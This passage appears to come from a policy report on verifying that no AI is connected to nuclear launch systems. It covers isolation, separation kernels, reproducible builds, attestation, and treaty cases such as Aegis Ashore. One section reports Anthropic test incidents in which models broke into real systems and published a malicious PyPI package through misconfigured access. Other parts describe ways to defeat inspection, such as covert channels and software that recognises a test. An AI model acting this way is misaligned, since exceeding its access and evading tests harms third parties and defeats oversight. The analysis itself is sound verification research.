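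In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described the closely related problem of running a program without letting it pass information to anyone who should not have it. Even if its files and messages are blocked, a program can signal through side effects, for example by working the processor hard and then pausing in a pattern that another program on the same computer can detect. Lampson called such routes, which nobody designed to carry information, *covert channels*. His rules for confinement also apply to path tracing. If a confined program can call another program, the second program must be either trustworthy or confined too.

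### Physical separation, one-way links and manual steps

The simplest way to separate two components is to have no cable or radio link between them. This *physical isolation* rules out a network path, and inspectors can check much of it by looking, even if they know nothing about the software. But isolated computers still need updates and data, which people usually bring in on portable media. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached isolated computers on memory sticks.

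A *one-way link*, or data diode, lets information travel in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so the receiving end cannot send anything back. In the seven-part example, the host could use one to copy the console's status to the display without letting anything from the display return along the fibre.

A one-way link guarantees the direction of data flow, not the content, so a link from the model to the console would still be a machine path. A military host could easily miss this, because armed forces often use one-way links to bring data into a secret network while preventing secrets from leaving. If the launch console is on the secret network and the AI is outside it, a link installed for secrecy allows data to flow towards the console, which is the direction a claim of no connection must rule out.

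A manual step replaces a direct data connection with a person. An officer who retypes coordinates may notice an error, and retyping prevents a hidden file from travelling with the numbers. A key switch can provide a stronger guarantee, depending on how it is wired. If the launch current has to pass through the switch's metal contacts, no software can complete the circuit while the switch is open. In many modern systems, however, the switch only sends its position to a computer, and faulty or malicious software could act as if someone had turned the key. The two designs can look identical from the front, so auditors have to trace the wiring.

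A two-person rule adds a second officer with a second key, far enough from the first that one person can't turn both. This protects against one officer acting alone or making a mistake, but it does little to reduce the AI's influence if both officers have read the same display.

### Separation kernels

AI and protected software sometimes have to share a computer, for example in a vehicle with little room. A *separation kernel* is a small operating-system core that divides a computer into partitions and lets data pass between them only where a written policy permits it. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2013) that the seL4 kernel can enforce such a policy. Their proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, not just its design, and a computer checked every step.

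The policy is a graph much like the auditors' drawing, with partitions as points and permitted flows as arrows. The theorem compares two states of the computer that are identical in a chosen partition, in every partition allowed to send it information, and in the scheduler, which decides what runs next. The states may differ everywhere else. After any equal number of steps, the chosen partition must still look the same in both. If the chosen partition is the console's, and no arrows lead to it from the AI's partition, nothing stored in the AI's partition can affect it.

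This differs slightly from the 1982 definition. Murray and colleagues showed that the contents of the other partitions don't matter. They didn't delete those partitions' actions, because the kernel gives each partition its turn on a fixed timetable, whatever the partition does.

The proof assumes that all the software in the partitions is malicious and working together to break the policy. A verifier therefore doesn't have to understand the AI model, or even know which model it is.

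The policy can also permit flows through an intermediary, so that A may send to B and B to C, but A may not send directly to C. Reid, in notes on John Rushby's 1992 report *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, considers it the accepted way to extend noninterference to such arrangements. They are useful to designers, who can put a checking program between two partitions, but they can mislead an auditor. If a model sends a target to a checking program that forwards it to the console, the system may obey its policy and still contain a machine path from the AI to the console. To support a claim that no such path exists, the policy must not permit any chain of flows from the AI to the console.

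The earlier proof that seL4's code matches its specification took about 25 person-years, and the information-flow proof took another 51 person-months over 21 months. The information-flow proof revealed several channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel deletes an object only when the last reference to it disappears, so a deletion could reveal to one partition whether another still held a reference. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by restricting how the system may be set up. A host set up without this restriction loses the guarantee, even if it runs the same code.

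The proof also depends on the rest of the computer. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code among the parts that the proof assumes to be correct. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that no device misuses *direct memory access*, the ability to write to memory without going through the processor. Graphics processors and other AI chips normally use direct memory access, so the proof might not cover a shared computer with one attached. The host would have to verify the software that drives the chip, or find hardware that reliably limits where the chip can write.

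Timing is another gap. *Time Protection (2018)* treats memory separation as a solved problem, but not timing. Two partitions that share a processor's fast memory can slow each other down, and a program can extract a message by measuring the delays. Sison (2026) recounts that earlier tests on x86 and Arm processors found some of these channels impossible to close because the chips had no instruction for clearing parts of their internal state. Work on proofs that cover timing continues.

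This gap matters less for an absence claim than for keeping secrets. The console would need software that measures the delays and acts on the result, and there is no reason to include such software in an ordinary console. An honest host can therefore mostly disregard timing signals, but a dishonest one could plant a receiver in the console, so a suspicious verifier has to inspect the console's software as well as the kernel. AI could also delay an order by using up shared resources, which would matter if the host had claimed that AI can't stop an act.

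A verifier has to ask which version of seL4 the host uses and on which processor, because not every property is available for every platform and configuration, according to seL4's documentation. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains many of the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. In June it had relaxed one of the most inconvenient requirements, a single timetable built into the kernel for the system's whole lifetime, so the system can now load different timetables for different phases, such as start-up and normal operation. Proofcraft also finished proving that a version for mixing critical and less critical tasks works correctly on RISC-V processors, but that proof does not show that this version prevents information flow.

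### AI has made proofs cheaper

Until recently, few hosts could afford to prove much about their software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

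The proofs show that a program started at any of 239 specified entry points will finish without crashing, failing an internal check or misusing memory, given any input under 64 megabytes. This property is narrower than noninterference, so those few weeks are not directly comparable to seL4's 25 person-years. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux, and a real computer may differ from the model.

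A second project deals with the more common x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux program. Experts guided AI models through the work. Because the proof concerns the machine code itself, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced that code.

For rivals, the best feature of these methods is that the verifier doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Even the host's AI can write it, because the verifier can check it with its own copy of the checking program. But the verifier needs the launch system's software and its specification, which the host may want to keep secret, and evidence that the system runs that software.

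The verifier also has to read the theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked an AI system to put into formal language the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI system specified that *x* must be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the condition could never be met and the false statement became provable. A careless or dishonest host could similarly prove that a model has no effect on a console by assuming that the model never sends anything.

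AI can also make errors when it describes an existing program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which specifications written by leading models scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real code. An audit team therefore still needs experts, but they can focus on the specification and assumptions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

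Using AI to write these proofs creates a problem for a host that claims no AI was used in development. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way, which clearly counts as writing software. Even a proof that leaves the code unchanged could count as testing. The host would have to state an exception for AI-written proofs or pay people to write them.

### Systems that were not isolated

In 2019, security researchers found nearly three dozen American election systems connected to the internet in ten states, although many election officials had said that such systems were never online. Zetter (2019), in *Critical U.S. Election Systems Have Been Left Exposed Online Despite Official Denials*, reported that counties used the equipment to receive vote totals on election night. It was supposed to be online only briefly, but some of it had stayed connected for months. One of the researchers, Kevin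 Skoglund, said that some officials hadn't known the systems were online because the vendor had installed them without local oversight.

The vendor, Election Systems & Software, replied that the computers that counted votes sat behind a firewall and that nobody could reach them from the public internet. A firewall blocks unwanted traffic, but it is also a computer that someone can misconfigure. An auditor would therefore draw it as a link with a filter on it, whereas the vendor treated it as no link at all. The officials' statements seem to have been sincere, but a search from outside contradicted them, and an honest host can likewise be wrong when it says that no connection exists.

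A set of AI tests went wrong for a similar reason. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but in each case a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside partner, which Anthropic had named in July as Irregular, had built the test environment. As in the election case, the organisation that said the system was isolated had not built it.

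One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake.

Auditors could avoid that ambiguity by setting up their own server outside the supposedly isolated system and trying to contact it from inside. If a message arrives, there is a connection, but if nothing arrives, they have ruled out only the routes they tried. They would also have to repeat the test after changes, since altering one setting can open a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given a model internet access. A declaration of that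 system could have been accurate, because the people running it knew about the link.

Anthropic also had trouble establishing how many of its tests had been exposed to the internet. In July it reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 records of runs in which it believed a model could have had access. The search missed a set of runs that also had access. Staff noticed them in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Outsiders who checked only the runs on the July list would also have missed the fourth incident.

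## Inspecting software and hardware for hidden AI

After an architecture audit, the verifier usually still has to examine the inside of a few components, such as the console that turns an officer's entries into an order. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expected states to find the attempt "far too intrusive". They had in mind a drone that is allowed to find, track and rank targets but has to wait for a person's "go" signal. Making it fully autonomous might take only a software switch or a new program.

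The paper's argument raises three difficulties. It is hard to establish everything a program can do, armed forces will not open their code to outsiders, and the host can load a different version after the inspectors leave. The paper states the first two outright, and the third follows from its remark about new programs. A technique that overcomes one may do nothing about the others.

The drone is also a particularly hard case, because AI is allowed on board and the forbidden feature could be a single line of code that skips the officer's approval. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on its mission. Inspectors have to understand how such a weapon's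 software behaves to support a claim that AI has no authority over it. The claim that a launch console contains no trained model is broader, but it can be easier to check, because inspectors can look for the model's large block of numbers and the code that multiplies by them. Similarly, Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, since most of them have no room for a crew.

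### Rice's theorem and its limits

There is a mathematical reason why it is hard to establish what a program can do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever fire a weapon without approval. If such a checker existed, it could also tell whether any harmless calculation *Q* ever finishes, by checking a new program that runs *Q* and then fires without approval. That program would fire if and only if *Q* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes.

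Inspection can work despite Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A verifier can use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown" and treat that result as a failure. The host then has to write software simple enough to pass, for example with a fixed limit on every loop and no code that rewrites itself. The proofs about the seL4 separation kernel show that this is possible for a program of several thousand lines.

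The theorem also applies only to a program's behaviour. A procedure can determine whether a file contains ten million trained weights, because that depends on how the program is written. A host could try to disguise the weights by scattering them among ordinary data or calculating them when the program starts. Inspectors could respond by requiring an explanation for every block of data, and a short program has few places to hide weights.

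Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes in advance. Research on the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all AI experts would accept. This is a serious problem if a host keeps a model in its weapon and makes promises about what the model will do. It matters much less if the host claims that there is no model, because inspectors then only have to check whether a network is present, not explain how it works.

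### Why passing a test does not show absence

If inspectors ran the console through a thousand scripted drills instead of examining its code, good results would only show how it behaves in those drills. A program that changes its behaviour only when it receives one secret number would pass them all, and so would a program that can recognise a drill.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software of the second kind from 2009 to 2015. American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. The engine software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars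 worldwide had the software, and they passed official tests for years.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. In *How They Did It* (2017), Moritz Contag and colleagues located the code itself in copies of the engine software, but by then they knew what to look for.

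Inspectors cannot test a launch system in the condition they care about, which is a real nuclear crisis. They could feed the console simulated signals through its normal connectors, to make a drill look as real as possible to the software inside. But armed forces have good reason to mark exercises clearly, to avoid another false alarm like the one in November 1979. A hidden AI program could detect those markings and stay inactive during the test.

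### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Armed forces would be reluctant to show their code to a rival, but the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei let specialists vetted by the British government read its code for more than a decade. Huawei became prominent in Britain after BT chose it for a major network upgrade in 2004. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for weaknesses in the products it sold to British networks.

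Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the centre's main obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff needed the level of security clearance that the intelligence services require, and the managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. After a parliamentary committee asked for stronger oversight, the government set up a board in 2014 with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

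The centre also had to protect Huawei's secrets. When it moved to new premises in 2018, British security teams assessed the building as secure, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all of the company's source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). Rival states could also use a room that both sides have approved, under agreed limits known as managed access.

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. If the binary in a British phone mast did not come from the source code the centre had read, the centre had inspected the wrong code. The board therefore wanted the centre to build each product from the source code it held and show that the resulting binary was equivalent to the one in use.

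The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code, extracted for the features British operators had bought. In 2015 the board nevertheless reported that risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2016 it called matching source to binary "a very challenging requirement" but thought the early work showed promise. It also observed that a small change in a product's version number did not always mean a small change in the code.

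The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated the favourable verdict but also raised the problem of the partial deliveries. The board had therefore given three favourable verdicts on work that relied on incomplete code.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) changed the verdict, offering only "limited assurance". Huawei had by then resent all the source code, and every new package contained more code than the old one. Huawei and the centre had also picked four products for a trial, but had managed to repeatedly build a match to the version on sale for only one of them.

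In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported no material progress. No British operator had been able to install the one product that matched, because it needed software versions their networks lacked. The board traced the trouble to how Huawei built its software. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, some compilers could produce different output from the same source, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre, which had 38 staff, also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators during 2018.

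The 2020 report recorded progress on this point. The centre had verified eight product builds, but each match took special effort and was not a routine result of Huawei's process. Operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse different code for each operator. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded further progress on matching but no overall improvement in software quality. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

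American sanctions had made it harder for the centre to buy testing equipment, so Huawei and the government moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* later required operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government has since replaced the committee's work with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

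The case weakens the claim that nobody will let outsiders inspect their code, but Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate that a rival's armed forces would lack. It also shows how long an inspection can go on before anyone establishes that the code is complete. The board blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. But a dishonest host could deliberately keep its build process just as disorganised and blame every mismatch on that.

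The centre, however, had a much bigger job than a launch-console inspector would. It had to search dozens of complicated products for every kind of weakness, and the products kept changing. Console inspectors could check only whether AI can affect the output of one small program.

### Hashes and reproducible builds

Making the build process repeatable and comparing the results exactly would solve Huawei's matching problem. A *cryptographic hash* is a short number calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Inspectors can therefore check whether two large programs are identical by comparing their hashes.

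A *reproducible build* is one in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a compiler inserting the current time or processing files in whatever order the disk returns them. Programmers can remove these differences, and volunteers have done so for most of the software packages in Debian, a free operating system.

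For a launch console, the host would freeze the source code and record the exact compiler and settings. Inspectors would read the source code, compile it on their own clean computer and calculate the hash of the result. They would then use their own equipment to copy the binary from the console's memory chips and calculate its hash. If the hashes match, the console contains the program whose source code they read, at least in the memory they examined.

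This still relies on the compiler being trustworthy. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to programs it compiles. It also adds the code that does this to new copies of itself, so the back door doesn't appear in any source code. If both sides use that compiler, their hashes will match even though both binaries contain the back door. They can reduce this risk by checking the compiler against an independently written one, or by proving properties of the machine code directly.

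Hashes also help inspectors detect whether the host has loaded something else since their last visit. They can record the hash on one visit and check it on the next without reading the code again. The host can also store the program in a chip that nobody can rewrite electronically, under the inspectors' seal. To change the program, someone would have to break the seal and swap the chip. This increases the reinstatement time, which is how long the host would need to connect AI after an inspection, though a change is still possible.

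Gubrud and Altmann argue that a host that wants a secret autonomous option faces another obstacle, because militarily useful autonomous weapons would probably need extensive testing, which is difficult to hide. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2013, because many armed forces openly test weapons with AI targeting and a host could learn most of what it needs from a permitted programme. It also never applied well to a launch console, where a hidden feature could need very little testing.

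### Attestation

Between visits, inspectors can't open the console and read its memory chips. They could request the hash of the console's software, but a program designed to deceive them could send the expected hash. *Attestation* addresses this by using a part of the hardware that the software cannot alter to report the hash.

**Measure.** When the computer starts, a small piece of permanent code runs first. It calculates the hash of the next program before letting that program run, and the next program does the same for the one after it. A protected register in the chip combines the results. If *r* is the register's current value, *m* is the new hash and *H* is the hash function, the register changes to

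*H*(*r* followed by *m*).

Software can add to the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. After three programs have loaded, the value depends on all three and on the order in which they loaded.

The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a secret key that is supposed to stay on the chip. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report.

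The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's records, confirms that the random number is correct, and compares the register's value with the value it calculated from the inspected software.

A correct report shows that a genuine chip loaded the approved programs at startup, but it doesn't necessarily cover files that those programs open later. A trained model is mostly data, so an approved program that can read a file of weights could load a model without changing the measured software. The approved software therefore has to reject any file it hasn't measured. The report also doesn't show which machine the chip is in. Unless inspectors have sealed the chip into the equipment, a host could use an approved console to answer the verifier's questions while a different one controls the launcher.

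The verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever issued its key. If the host made the chip, it may have kept a copy of the key or designed the chip to sign false measurements, so the signed report is no better evidence than the host's own word. If the verifier made the chip, the host has to trust the verifier, and no nuclear power would want a rival's chip inside its launch system.

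The host could supply a large batch of chips, and the verifier could pick some at random to install and others to take apart, so that neither side has to accept the other's chips blindly. This would catch a flaw present in every chip if the verifier could recognise it under a microscope, but that is very hard when a chip has billions of transistors. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser suggested a simpler solution for equipment that inspects nuclear warheads. They built a detector around a 1970s processor, which has only a few thousand transistors and was made before anyone had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose. A chip that simple could also run a basic launch console.

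Even a genuine chip is vulnerable while the host has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel server using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to its memory. Companies that rent computers in a guarded data centre may be able to accept this weakness. It is much worse for arms control, where the party with physical access to the machine is the one under suspicion.

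### Checking secret software without reading it

A host might accept all of this and still refuse to show its source code. A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The host would give the verifier the hash of its secret program, along with a zero-knowledge proof that a program with this hash passes an agreed check. The check could be that the program comes with a valid proof of noninterference.

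Producing such a proof can take thousands of times as much computation as running the check, which might be acceptable for a small program that rarely changes. The proof would apply only to a file, so the verifier would still need attestation or a physical reading of the memory chips to know that the console runs that file.

The host could use the same mathematics to prove that a single order matches what an approved program would produce from a recorded set of inputs. The proof would not show whether an AI model had advised the officer who typed in those inputs.

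*Confidential computing* achieves something similar with hardware. A processor keeps a program and its data encrypted and separate from the rest of the computer, so even the computer's owner can't see them. The two sides could agree on a scanning program, run it on the host's secret code in a neutral place, and receive only "pass" or "fail". The host wouldn't have to put a foreign chip in its launch system, but both sides would have to trust the chip that does the scanning, and neither could let the other have unsupervised access to it.

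*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification for AI development and use that involves thousands of high-end chips. The layers include security features in AI chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. Like much recent work on verifying AI agreements, the paper addresses a different problem from proving that AI is absent. Its methods could help to show what a known data centre is doing, but a claim that no AI is connected to a critical decision must also cover ordinary computers, which may have no AI chip to monitor.

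### Physical signs of AI

Large models need hardware that inspectors can recognise without reading any software. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 of these chips. The host would probably use two servers with eight chips each, which together draw about 20 kilowatts and turn nearly all of it into heat.

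In a small underground command post, inspectors could find those servers by looking in the equipment racks, or detect them by checking the electricity meter and the cooling system. If the whole site can supply and cool only 5 kilowatts of electronics, the two servers can't be running there. At a large air base, 20 kilowatts would not stand out from the power used by the hangars and workshops. Satellites can spot the data centres used to train the largest models, but running a finished model for one headquarters takes far less equipment.

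The model could also run in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, receiving questions from an officer's terminal and sending back answers as text. A thousand words take up about 6 kilobytes, so even a slow radio link would be enough. Evidence from power and cooling is therefore useful only if inspectors have also traced the cables and antennas, and even then it rules out only models too big for the computers already on the site.

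An ordinary laptop can run a language model with 8 billion weights, which fits into 4 gigabytes if each weight takes up four bits. Many new laptops and phones also have small AI accelerators built into their main processors, so a host that buys modern equipment can't easily claim to have none.

Models that recognise objects or classify radar signals can be smaller still. MobileNet, an image-recognition model published by Google in 2017, has about 4 million weights and needs roughly 570 million multiplications per image. A processor that does 10 billion multiplications a second could handle about 17 images a second, without a special chip or a noticeable change in electricity use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list AI-enabled weapons as small as quadcopters and disposable drones. The electronics for steering such a drone by remote control may look the same from the outside as those that let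 it choose a target.

Memory sets a firmer limit, because a computer with *M* bytes of memory can hold at most 8*M*/*b* weights at once if each weight takes up *b* bits. An old console with 64 kilobytes could hold only about 130,000 four-bit weights, even if they filled its memory. Inspectors could therefore rule out a language model in that console just by examining its memory chips and connections. They would still have to read its software to rule out a small classifier, because a 1990s neural network that recognized handwritten digits had only about 60,000 weights.

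## How states have tried to show that a weapon lacks a capability

No state has yet had to convince a rival that a weapon contains no AI, but several have tried to show that a weapon couldn't do certain things, such as fire a banned missile or drop a nuclear bomb. They faced much the same difficulty, because the verifier distrusted them and they had secrets to keep.

### Aegis Ashore in Romania and Poland

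In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty still allowed ship-launched missiles and missile-defence interceptors.

In May 2016 an American missile defence base became operational in Romania. It is part of Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of a warship's radar and launchers. Its 24 SM-3 interceptors are designed to hit ballistic missiles in space, but they sit in Mk 41 launchers, which the US Navy also uses at sea to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at targets on land. Firing a Tomahawk from Romania would have broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and Russia argued that putting the launchers there already did.

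In 2015, Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, answered that Aegis Ashore lacked essential parts for launching an attack missile, though he conceded that it "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", according to Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. The State Department repeated the claim in a fact sheet of 8 December 2017, writing that the system had neither the software nor the fire-control electronics and supporting equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. It added that the site had never held or launched a banned missile, and that the basing agreements with Romania and Poland recorded its defensive purpose. Defense Mirror reproduced most of the fact sheet in *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017).

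Russia could not check the main claim from outside, because the missing software and hardware would have been inside buildings and the launcher looked the same as on a ship. American publicity didn't help. In its fact sheet *Aegis Ashore*, as archived in 2013, the Missile Defense Agency promised "the same components" as on new destroyers, including the launching system and the computer processors. By 2016 the agency had changed the wording to "similar combat system elements", which may simply have been more accurate, but a suspicious reader could take the change as a cover story.

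In *Russia may have violated the INF Treaty* (2019), Postol, an emeritus professor at MIT, called the State Department's claim "simply not true". According to Postol, SM-3s and Tomahawks come in canisters that look identical from outside and connect to the launcher through the same 145-pin plug. Electronics in each canister identify its missile to the launch computer. Postol compared this to plugging a new kind of drive into a laptop, which may need a small piece of software (a driver) before it can read the drive.

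This is good evidence that the launcher itself would not prevent anyone from firing a Tomahawk, but weaker evidence about the rest of the base, because Postol relied on published images and descriptions to conclude that the electronics on land were unmodified. An inspection could have found that some of the equipment was missing.

By 2019 the American and Russian governments were in effect arguing about reinstatement time, meaning how long it would take to give the base in Romania the ability it supposedly lacked. Vladimir Putin said that firing Tomahawks from there "only requires software tweaks" and doubted that the Americans would tell even their European partners which software they used (Associated Press, *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response*, 2019). A Pentagon spokesman said the conversion would take "industrial-level construction", with major new equipment as well as software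 changes (Associated Press, *Putin orders Russia to respond after US missile test*).

Both men were speaking after an American test on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended. A Tomahawk fired from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California, hit a target more than 500 kilometres away. A Pentagon spokesperson told Willett that the system tested was not Aegis Ashore, according to *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile* describes the launcher as the same one used in Romania but in a different configuration.

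The test proved that a Mk 41 on land can fire a Tomahawk if someone supplies the right control equipment. It didn't show whether Romania had that equipment, so Putin overstated the result when he said it had made Russia's case "indisputable". The test did suggest that supplying the equipment need not be a huge job. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, the Pentagon appeared to have bolted a launcher to a trailer, and officials had announced the test only in March. The US Army later developed the idea into a mobile weapon called Typhon, which carries four Mk 41 cells in a 40-foot container, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Missiles and Russian Dachas*.

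The United States' legal case was stronger than its technical one. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a launcher broke the treaty only if it had fired a banned missile from the ground, which no Mk 41 had done while the treaty was in force. The base could therefore have been legal even if it was able to fire Tomahawks.

In October 2020 Putin proposed that each side check the other. *Russia Expands Proposal for Moratorium on INF-Range Missiles* (Arms Control Association, 2020) reports that Russia wanted to examine the Aegis Ashore sites and would in return open military facilities in Kaliningrad to show that they held no 9M729s. The United States had said that this Russian cruise missile violated the INF Treaty. According to the statement published by the Russian Mission to the UN (2020), the goal was to "confirm the absence" of the kind of missiles the treaty had banned.

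The United States made a similar offer in January 2022, in a confidential reply to Russia's demands for security guarantees. The Spanish newspaper El País published the reply on 2 February. The United States offered to discuss "a transparency mechanism to confirm the absences of Tomahawk cruise missiles" at the Romanian and Polish sites, as quoted in The Independent. In exchange, it wanted similar transparency at two Russian missile bases of its choosing. It would also have to consult its allies, including Romania and Poland, according to the full text in MEMRI's *Confidential NATO, U.S. Responses To Russian Demand For Security Guarantees* (2022). PISM's *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands* (2022) notes that the Pentagon confirmed the document was genuine, and interprets the mechanism as inspections. The Polish site was still unfinished, and the US Navy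 took control of it only in December 2023 (Lawhorn, *Missile Defense System in Poland Could Be Operational by Summer*, 2024).

This offer covered a weaker claim than the State Department had made in 2017. Inspectors who opened all 24 cells in Romania and found 24 interceptors would have learned that no Tomahawks were in the launchers that day, but not whether the base could fire one. To test that, they would have had to examine the fire-control equipment and software, and the published reply doesn't mention either.

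Russia replied on 17 February that it was "possible to consider" such checks, but only as part of a package that included an end to NATO's expansion, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022). A week later it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the inspections never happened. The Federation of American Scientists had already suggested in 2019 that no amount of transparency might satisfy Putin, who seemed to object mainly to having American missile defences in Europe at all.

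In its reply, Russia also complained that the United States had ignored a display of the 9M729 and its launcher in January 2019. But a static display is poor evidence of a missile's range. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that a cruise missile's maximum range depends on its fuel, altitude and route, so even watching a single flight is unlikely to reveal it.

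A host that wants to show that a command post has no AI could easily end up in the position the United States was in with the Mk 41. The Mk 41 is a general-purpose launcher, which makes sense on a crowded ship, and armed forces have equally good reasons to buy general-purpose computers. If the command post uses the same servers and network as another post that runs AI, the host's claim depends on what software is installed. A rival will ask how long it would take to install the missing software, as Putin did.

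### Bombers and launch tubes under SALT II and New START

The Congressional Research Service notes that past arms control agreements required similar systems with different purposes to have *functionally related observable differences*, while the INF Treaty did not. Such differences are features that a rival can see and that affect what the system can do. For instance, a tanker aircraft based on a bomber might have no bomb-bay doors. A satellite can photograph the difference, and the aircraft can't drop bombs until someone rebuilds it.

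Visible differences that showed a weapon lacked a capability were central to SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979. The treaty did not provide for on-site inspections, so each side had to count the other's weapons with satellites and other remote sensors. The Soviet Union agreed, for example, to give 31 tanker versions of its Myasishchev bomber visible features showing that they could not serve as bombers. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both sides largely followed it for several years.

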